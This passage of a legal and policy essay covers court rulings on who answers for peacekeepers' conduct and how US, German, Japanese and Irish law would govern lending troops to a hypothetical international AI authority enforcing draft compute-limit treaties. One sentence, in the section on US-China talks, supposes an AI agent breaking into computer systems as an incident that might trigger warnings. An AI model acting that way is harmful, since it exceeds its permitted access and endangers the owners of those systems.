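The European Court of Human Rights at first took a position much more favorable to states. In March 2000, boys in Kosovo found unexploded cluster bombs left from NATO's air campaign. One bomb killed Gadaf Behrami and badly injured his brother Bekim. Their father filed a complaint against France, whose troops led the NATO force in that area and had not marked or cleared the site. The court joined his case with that of a man the same force had detained for months.

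The European Court of Human Rights declared both complaints inadmissible in May 2007. Its test was whether the Security Council had kept "ultimate authority and control" over the force and delegated only operational command. The Court found that the Council had done so, because it had authorised the force, defined its mandate and required reports. The conduct of NATO troops in Kosovo was therefore attributable to the UN, over which the Court has no jurisdiction.

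This is hard to defend. The UN did not choose the NATO commander, could not give him orders and had no say in where French soldiers looked for bombs. If the Council's general authority is enough, a state can avoid responsibility by obtaining a resolution, and its victims cannot sue the UN instead. The International Law Commission preferred the test of effective control partly because it depends on what actually happened in the field.

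The Court retreated from Behrami in July 2011. British forces in Iraq had held Hilal Al-Jedda, a dual Iraqi and British national, for more than three years without charge. Britain argued that its troops belonged to a multinational force authorised by the Security Council and that, as in Behrami, the UN was responsible. The judges found that the Council had neither effective control nor ultimate authority and control over the detention. They also held that the Council's resolution permitted internment but did not require it, and so did not displace Al-Jedda's right to liberty. The Court ordered Britain to pay him €25,000.

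The judges said that the two forces had different relationships to the UN, and did not admit to changing the test. They never overruled Behrami. But it is difficult to see why the Security Council had ultimate control in Kosovo but not in Iraq, when it had authorised both forces and directed neither. Al-Jedda is better reasoned and the safer guide. On its reasoning, the European Court of Human Rights would probably hold Albania responsible for the conduct of its own soldiers in Gaza.

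In 2014 the Court went further and held the Netherlands responsible for its poor investigation into the death of Azhar Jaloud, a passenger killed when Dutch soldiers shot at a car at an Iraqi checkpoint. The soldiers were serving in a sector under British command, but the Netherlands was still responsible, partly because it had kept full command of them.

| Case | Who directed the troops | Who was responsible |
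|---|---|---|
| Behrami, 2007 | NATO, with the Council's authorisation | The UN |
| Al-Jedda, 2011 | A coalition and the British army, with the Council's authorisation | Britain |
| Nuhanović and Mustafić, 2013 | The UN and the Dutch government | The Netherlands, possibly with the UN |
| Jaloud, 2014 | A British-led division and Dutch officers | The Netherlands |
| Mothers of Srebrenica, 2019: before 11 p.m. on 11 July | The UN | The UN |
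| Mothers of Srebrenica, 2019: the evacuation | The UN and the Dutch government | The Netherlands, for a tenth of the losses |

### Does liability change what states send?

Under the Dutch judgments, a government that joins in a UN commander's decisions about its battalion may have to pay damages, whereas the UN is responsible for orders the commander gives alone. A government guided by these judgments would interfere less, so in theory liability supports the UN's own rule against national instructions.

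A government probably would not behave this way in a crisis. Dutch ministers intervened in July 1995 because their soldiers were in danger and the mission had collapsed, and ministers in that position today would surely do the same. A government that fears being blamed for other people's orders may also draw the opposite lesson and lend troops only where it can supervise them closely, and it can avoid the problem by sending none.

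Dutch practice gives some support to the idea of closer control, but very little to the idea that judgments keep troops at home. In 2000 the Netherlands amended its constitution to require the government to inform parliament before sending forces to uphold the international legal order. Article 100 gives parliament no formal veto, although a Dutch government would find it very hard to go ahead against a majority. Late that year the Netherlands sent a battalion of marines to the UN mission in Ethiopia and Eritrea for six months, under a Dutch force commander. The Srebrenica massacre had evidently made Dutch politicians more careful, but the amendment and the deployment both came more than a decade before the Supreme Court held the state liable.

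The first judgment came on 6 September 2013. Eight weeks later, the Dutch government announced that it would send about 380 people, including special forces, to the UN mission in Mali, along with attack helicopters. This suggests that liability was not a strong deterrent. The Dutch left Mali in the spring of 2019, before the second judgment, so that ruling cannot explain their departure.

One country's choices are weak evidence, and the wider pattern is also hard to interpret. Western states had largely stopped sending combat units to UN-commanded missions by the late 1990s, well before any court held one of them liable for its peacekeepers' conduct. The failures in Somalia and Bosnia explain that better than the later case law does. No study comparable to that of Lundgren and colleagues appears to have measured troop contributions before and after such rulings, and with so few rulings, a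 statistical test might not show much.

Britain responded to its Iraq cases with the Overseas Operations Act of 2021, which normally bars human rights claims brought more than six years after the event over operations abroad. The act does not affect control of troops or their numbers. Hasan Nuhanović began his case within eight years of the events he sued over and received his final judgment 18 years after them.

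## What domestic law would require before troops served an international AI authority

No international AI authority exists, so no government has had to decide whether to lend soldiers to one. Researchers have drafted treaties that would create such an authority, and the most detailed drafts contain clauses on the use of force. None of the constitutions, statutes and judgments on lending troops mentions AI, so the account below of how they would apply is legal inference.

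### Enforcement clauses in the draft treaties

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) remarked that many people wanted international rules on AI but few had written any down. It proposed a moratorium on dangerous AI development, borrowing from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. The fullest text so far is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is an American group that expects superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at every mental task, to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods.

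The proposed agreement starts with the United States and China. No party may allow an AI training run of more than 10²⁴ operations (single arithmetic steps), and runs above 10²² need approval and monitoring. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must keep the hardware in a monitored facility.

Under Article XII, a party "may undertake Protective Actions that are necessary and proportionate" where there is "credible evidence" that a state or anyone else is trying to develop superintelligence in breach of the rules. These actions range from cyber sabotage and the seizure of chips to "military actions to disable or destroy AI hardware". Except in emergencies, parties must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. They may not annex or permanently occupy territory, and they must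 publish their targets and the conditions under which they will stop. The article also applies to states outside the agreement, including any that have withdrawn after the required 12 months' notice.

Article XII uses the permissive word "may". The agreement's Executive Council, which at first consists only of the United States and China, can "recommend" Protective Actions but cannot order them. No party promises troops, and the draft does not provide for a commander. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the clause as acknowledging a right that states have. Abecassis, one of the drafters, has called the arrangement a "defensive military coalition".

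If Anyone Builds It published an earlier version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, online to accompany a 2025 book. It proposes a more conventional agency, with a 15-seat council that decides by majority with no veto. Five of the seats go to the Security Council's permanent members. The clause on force is almost the same.

That version states that its drafters are "not well-versed in international law", and the legal basis for force is the weakest part of both texts. Both rely on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". A training run is not an armed attack, however dangerous it may be. States that sign might be taken to have consented in advance, but a treaty cannot remove the rights of a state that never joined, and under Article 103 the Charter prevails over any conflicting agreement. An attack on a non-member's data centre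 would therefore be very hard to justify without a Security Council resolution. The lack of a resolution would also matter in domestic law, because several states allow deployments only with UN backing.

Some researchers expect countries to use force even without a treaty. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* describes a "Threat of Sabotage" scenario, in which countries interfere with each other's AI projects to protect the balance of power.

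### What governments had accepted by November 2026

Governments have agreed to much less. After President Trump met President Xi in Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" of what it calls super intelligence, and "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both the White House statement and one from China's State Council, which used nearly the same words but kept the term AI. Neither quoted passage mentions force, inspections or limits on training. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) noted that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement.

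Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the United States and China to notify each other of AI incidents, not to negotiate comprehensive controls. One of them, Paul Triolo, suggested that an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country might trigger a warning. Both governments would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report such incidents, and would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be to trigger a warning.

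In November Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said that the United States and China also expected to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. Sputnik, a Russian state agency, reported the remarks in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), and EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) gave a similar account the next day. UN member states have agreed to set up a scientific panel on AI, but SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, describes many of the talks on AI and security as still exploratory.

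Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. An authority with soldiers would need considerably more.

### Three ways to organise armed enforcement

Under a referral design, the AI authority would investigate violations and report them to the Security Council, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency can report a state that breaks its nuclear commitments. The Council could then authorise willing states to act under their own command, unless a permanent member vetoed the resolution. Two permanent members, the United States and China, are home to most leading AI developers, and each could veto action against its own developers, which are among the most likely to build a dangerous system.

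A second possibility is to revive Article 43. When the authority reported a violation, the Security Council would call on the units that member states had promised. The veto would remain, and someone would have to settle the question of command, which the Charter's drafters left open in 1945.

The third design would bypass the Council. Members would promise troops to the authority in its founding treaty, its governing body would call for them, and a commander it chose would take operational control. The MIRI drafts don't go this far. They leave each party free to attack a data centre with its own forces under its own officers, so no troops would serve under the authority, and the only domestic question would be whether that party's government may start the fighting.

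### Two hundred soldiers to close a data centre

Suppose the authority finds that a state outside the agreement is using 2,000 H100 chips for a prohibited training run. The state refuses to admit inspectors or stop the run. The plan is for 800 soldiers to seize the site and hold it for two weeks while engineers remove the chips, and the state's army may resist. The United States, Germany, Japan and Ireland each receive a request for 200 soldiers.

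| State and design | Approval needed | What could block participation | What remains unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States: Council authorises willing states | Congress, on Fisher's view; perhaps nobody beyond the President, on the Justice Department's | Congress refusing money or forbidding the operation | Whether a two-week seizure is a war in the constitutional sense |
| United States: Article 43 agreement | Congress approves the agreement once | A call for more troops, or other types, than the agreement covers | Whether the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit applies |
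| United States: authority's own call | A treaty and probably a new statute | No existing statute authorises it | Whether the President could rely on his own powers |
| Germany: Council authorises willing states | Bundestag consent to the mission | A vote against | Whether the emergency exception would apply |
| Germany: Article 43 agreement | Approval of the agreement, then consent to each mission | A vote against, even after Germany has promised the troops | Whether the Bundestag could ever give up the later vote |
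| Germany: authority's own call | The same two votes | Article 87a, if the authority is not a collective security system | Whether it is one |
| Japan: any of the three | None would be enough for combat | Article 9 as the government reads it | Whether a future government would read it differently |
| Ireland: Council authorises willing states | Cabinet and Dáil | A vote against | Little |
| Ireland: Article 43 agreement | Approval of the agreement, then cabinet and Dáil for each deployment | A vote against | Whether a binding promise would need a referendum |
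| Ireland: authority's own call | No approval is enough under present law | The lack of a UN resolution | Whether the 2026 Bill would change this |

For the United States, the referral design raises the same dispute as Korea and Libya, over whether the President can use force abroad without Congress's approval. Sending two hundred soldiers for two weeks is a small operation by the Justice Department's standards, but its Libya opinion relied partly on the absence of ground troops, and this operation would land troops in a state that might fight back. The President would also have to sign a certificate under the American Servicemembers' Protection Act, which he could nearly always do.

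An Article 43 agreement would give the President the clearest authority, provided it listed both the specialists needed to dismantle a data centre and any aircraft that might be used if the ground force failed.

The two sections on lending forces in the U.S. United Nations Participation Act would not help an authority outside the UN. Section 6 covers only agreements "with the Security Council", and section 7 covers requests "by the United Nations". Section 12 bars the use of money for peacekeeping contributions on any peacekeeping operation that the Council has not expressly authorised. A government might avoid that limit by calling the mission something other than peacekeeping, but the section gives some idea of how Congress would view an operation without the Council's authorisation.

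Executive branch lawyers would probably cite the Justice Department's 1996 opinion on UN command, whose reasoning could extend to a general chosen by an AI authority. But the opinion concerned operations in which the United States "may otherwise lawfully participate", so it might help a President choose the commander but would not authorize him to join the operation.

Congress would also have less reason than it had in 1945 to let the President commit troops without a second vote. It could accept that arrangement for the Security Council's calls partly because the United States could veto any call it disliked. On a 15-member council that decides by majority, the United States could lose the vote and still be asked for troops. I expect senators would demand something like Lodge's reservation or Wheeler's amendment, with a vote in Congress on each use of force.

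Germany could join a force authorised by the Council if the Bundestag agreed. It could not use the seven-day procedure for small missions, because soldiers seizing a defended building can expect combat. Given the Constitutional Court's Lisbon judgment, the Bundestag would still have to vote later even if Germany had an Article 43 agreement.

A call for troops from the authority itself raises the newer question in Germany of whether an organisation set up to control AI counts as a "system of mutual collective security" under Article 24(2). The Court accepted in 1994 that a defensive alliance such as NATO can be one if it is strictly committed to keeping the peace. Abecassis's description of the MIRI agreement as a defensive military coalition would support treating the authority as such a system, as would a founding treaty that clearly provided for joint military operations. The lack of a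 Council resolution would weaken the case, because a system that breaches the Charter by attacking states is not obviously committed to peace. German lawyers would also have to consider Article 26 of the Basic Law, which makes preparing a war of aggression unconstitutional.

Japan could not send combat troops under any of the designs. The host state has refused consent, which rules out a deployment under the five conditions, and the Japanese government has never accepted that its soldiers may fight on the Council's behalf. The 2015 security laws let Japan use force when a close partner is attacked, but only if the attack is an armed one and threatens Japan's own survival. A government convinced that superintelligence anywhere threatened Japan's survival might reinterpret the constitution again, as the government did in 2014. Otherwise, Japan could help with transport and supplies away from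 the fighting, but another of the 2015 laws requires a UN resolution and the Diet's advance approval for this.

For Ireland, the Security Council's resolution would satisfy the first part of the triple lock, and the cabinet and Dáil would still have to approve the deployment. As the law stood in early December 2026, Ireland could not send troops at the request of a separate authority alone. The Defence (Amendment) Bill might not change that, because the only bodies it would accept besides the UN are regional ones, and a worldwide AI authority is not obviously regional. The amendment promised to government backbenchers would also continue to require UN approval for peace enforcement, and this operation would probably fall into that category.

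A binding promise of troops might also require Ireland to hold a referendum. In 1987, in a case brought by Raymond Crotty, the Irish Supreme Court held that the government could not ratify a treaty limiting the state's freedom to decide its own foreign policy unless voters first amended the Constitution. An agreement that left the Dáil free to refuse each call for troops would probably not need a referendum.

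### Inspectors, guards, sanctions and sabotage

Most enforcement of an AI agreement would not involve soldiers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats detecting violations as a separate task from responding to them, and domestic law divides them in much the same way.

Inspectors are the easiest case, because rules on sending troops hardly apply to civilians who enter with the host's agreement. Under the MIRI draft, a state must admit a team within 24 hours of the Executive Council calling for a challenge inspection (a visit at short notice to a suspected site). The inspected state helps to choose the inspectors, and no state has to accept more than 20 such visits a year. A government that seconded military engineers as inspectors might have to check its rules on sending troops, particularly if the engineers carried weapons.

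Sending guards is more likely to run into legal limits. Suppose a state agrees to hand over its chips and asks for 100 soldiers to protect the warehouse. Section 7 would let the US President lend them as guards if the UN requested them for a peaceful mission, but not if a separate AI authority did. Ireland would need the full triple lock to send 100 armed soldiers as part of an international force. In Germany, the legal requirements would depend on whether there was a concrete reason to expect fighting. Japan would need the Diet's approval, and the work would have to be a kind of operation that its Act permits.

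Sanctions require far less from legislatures. If the Security Council ordered states to stop selling chips to the host, the President could enforce the order at once under section 5 of the Participation Act. The section also covers communications, so he might be able to cut some of a data centre's links with the United States. Anyone who wilfully broke his orders could face a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. Section 5 does not cover sanctions requested by a separate authority, but Presidents can control exports and freeze assets under other laws, and have done so freely without the UN.

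The existing rules are least suited to cyber sabotage. In a 2025 talk on the treaty idea, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher discussed enforcement measures that included destroying infrastructure. A government could attempt some of this by cyber operation without sending anyone abroad. The Irish triple lock applies to sending soldiers abroad, and section 6 of the American Act applies to forces supplied to the Council. German lawyers have argued about when a military cyber operation counts as an armed deployment, but no court has settled the question. If an intelligence agency carried out the operation, the rules on troops might not apply. A state could therefore disable a data centre with less parliamentary scrutiny than it would face for sending a small number of troops to guard it.

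### Safeguard or obstacle

An authority that could decide who trains advanced AI and send soldiers to stop others would hold unusual power. Scher and colleagues concede that their own agreement creates "some pathways for authoritarian risk", though they think the present course carries more. Their Executive Council would review each use of force, but it decides by consensus, so the United States could block a finding that it had bombed the wrong building. Votes in national parliaments would provide a check from outside the Council, and an authority that needed troops from several countries would have to persuade more than one parliament.

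How well parliamentary approval works as a check depends on the evidence. A case against a hidden data centre would rest largely on satellite images, informants and intercepted messages that governments were reluctant to publish. Congress and the House of Commons both voted for war in Iraq on the basis of intelligence about weapons that turned out not to exist. There is little reason to think members would be better at judging secret estimates of computing power. Parliamentary approval probably does more good by fixing limits beforehand, as a German mandate does. The MIRI draft requires a public statement of aims, but a state can issue it as the attack begins, or later if security requires.

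The main objection to these rules is the delay they would cause. An H100 chip can perform about 990 trillion operations a second. At half that speed, 2,000 of them would reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about 12 days. Under the MIRI procedure, an accused party to the agreement has five days just to explain itself. The UN troops that Lundgren and colleagues studied typically took four to six months to arrive, which would be too late to stop a 12-day run.

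Most of that delay, however, has little to do with parliaments. Even the shorter wait, where no vote was needed, was long enough for ten such runs in a row. Those figures also come from peacekeeping missions, and a government would move much faster if it thought the danger was extreme. Germany could use its emergency exception, and the Dáil can meet and vote within a day if the government wants.

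Uncertainty about domestic approval is a more serious problem than delay. Scher and colleagues describe deterrence as central to their agreement, and a government planning to cheat would look for signs that nobody would act. Whether the need for domestic approval weakens deterrence depends on how many states must agree to an operation. If four states each had an even chance of agreeing and decided independently, the chance that at least one would agree would be about 94 per cent, and the chance that all four would agree would be about 6 per cent. Real governments would not decide independently, because they would see similar evidence and watch each other. But the arithmetic suggests that an operation any one willing state can carry out is much more likely to go ahead than one that needs every promised contingent.

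Governments have also used their forces without the approvals that critics, and sometimes courts, thought necessary. Truman did so in Korea, Obama in Libya, Germany with its AWACS flights over Turkey, and Trump in Iran in June 2025. Scher and colleagues list the Iran strikes among their precedents for Protective Actions, and those strikes are probably the closest model for an attack on a data centre.

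This history weakens both arguments. If a President can send bombers within hours, American law neither makes enforcement too slow nor protects anyone from a mistaken attack. The rules are much firmer for ground troops from states such as Germany, Ireland and Japan. A German government lost in court over the AWACS flights, and it is hard to imagine a chancellor sending infantry after the Bundestag had refused. An authority would want troops from these states to hold a site and to keep the operation from looking like an American or Chinese raid, but it would not need them to destroy the site.

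I think the case for keeping the rules is stronger, especially if the authority could call on national troops itself. Removing the rules would barely speed up the states most able to attack, which can already move quickly. But it would remove the most reliable check on every other state, and a mistaken seizure could start a war.

Legislatures could still reduce the delay without giving up control. Congress could approve a small force in advance for a defined purpose, such as seizing chips after the Council confirms a violation, and let the approval expire after two years. This would follow section 6, but on narrower terms. The Bundestag would have to keep its vote on each mission, but it could arrange for a committee to see the intelligence early and for the full house to meet within 48 hours of a request.
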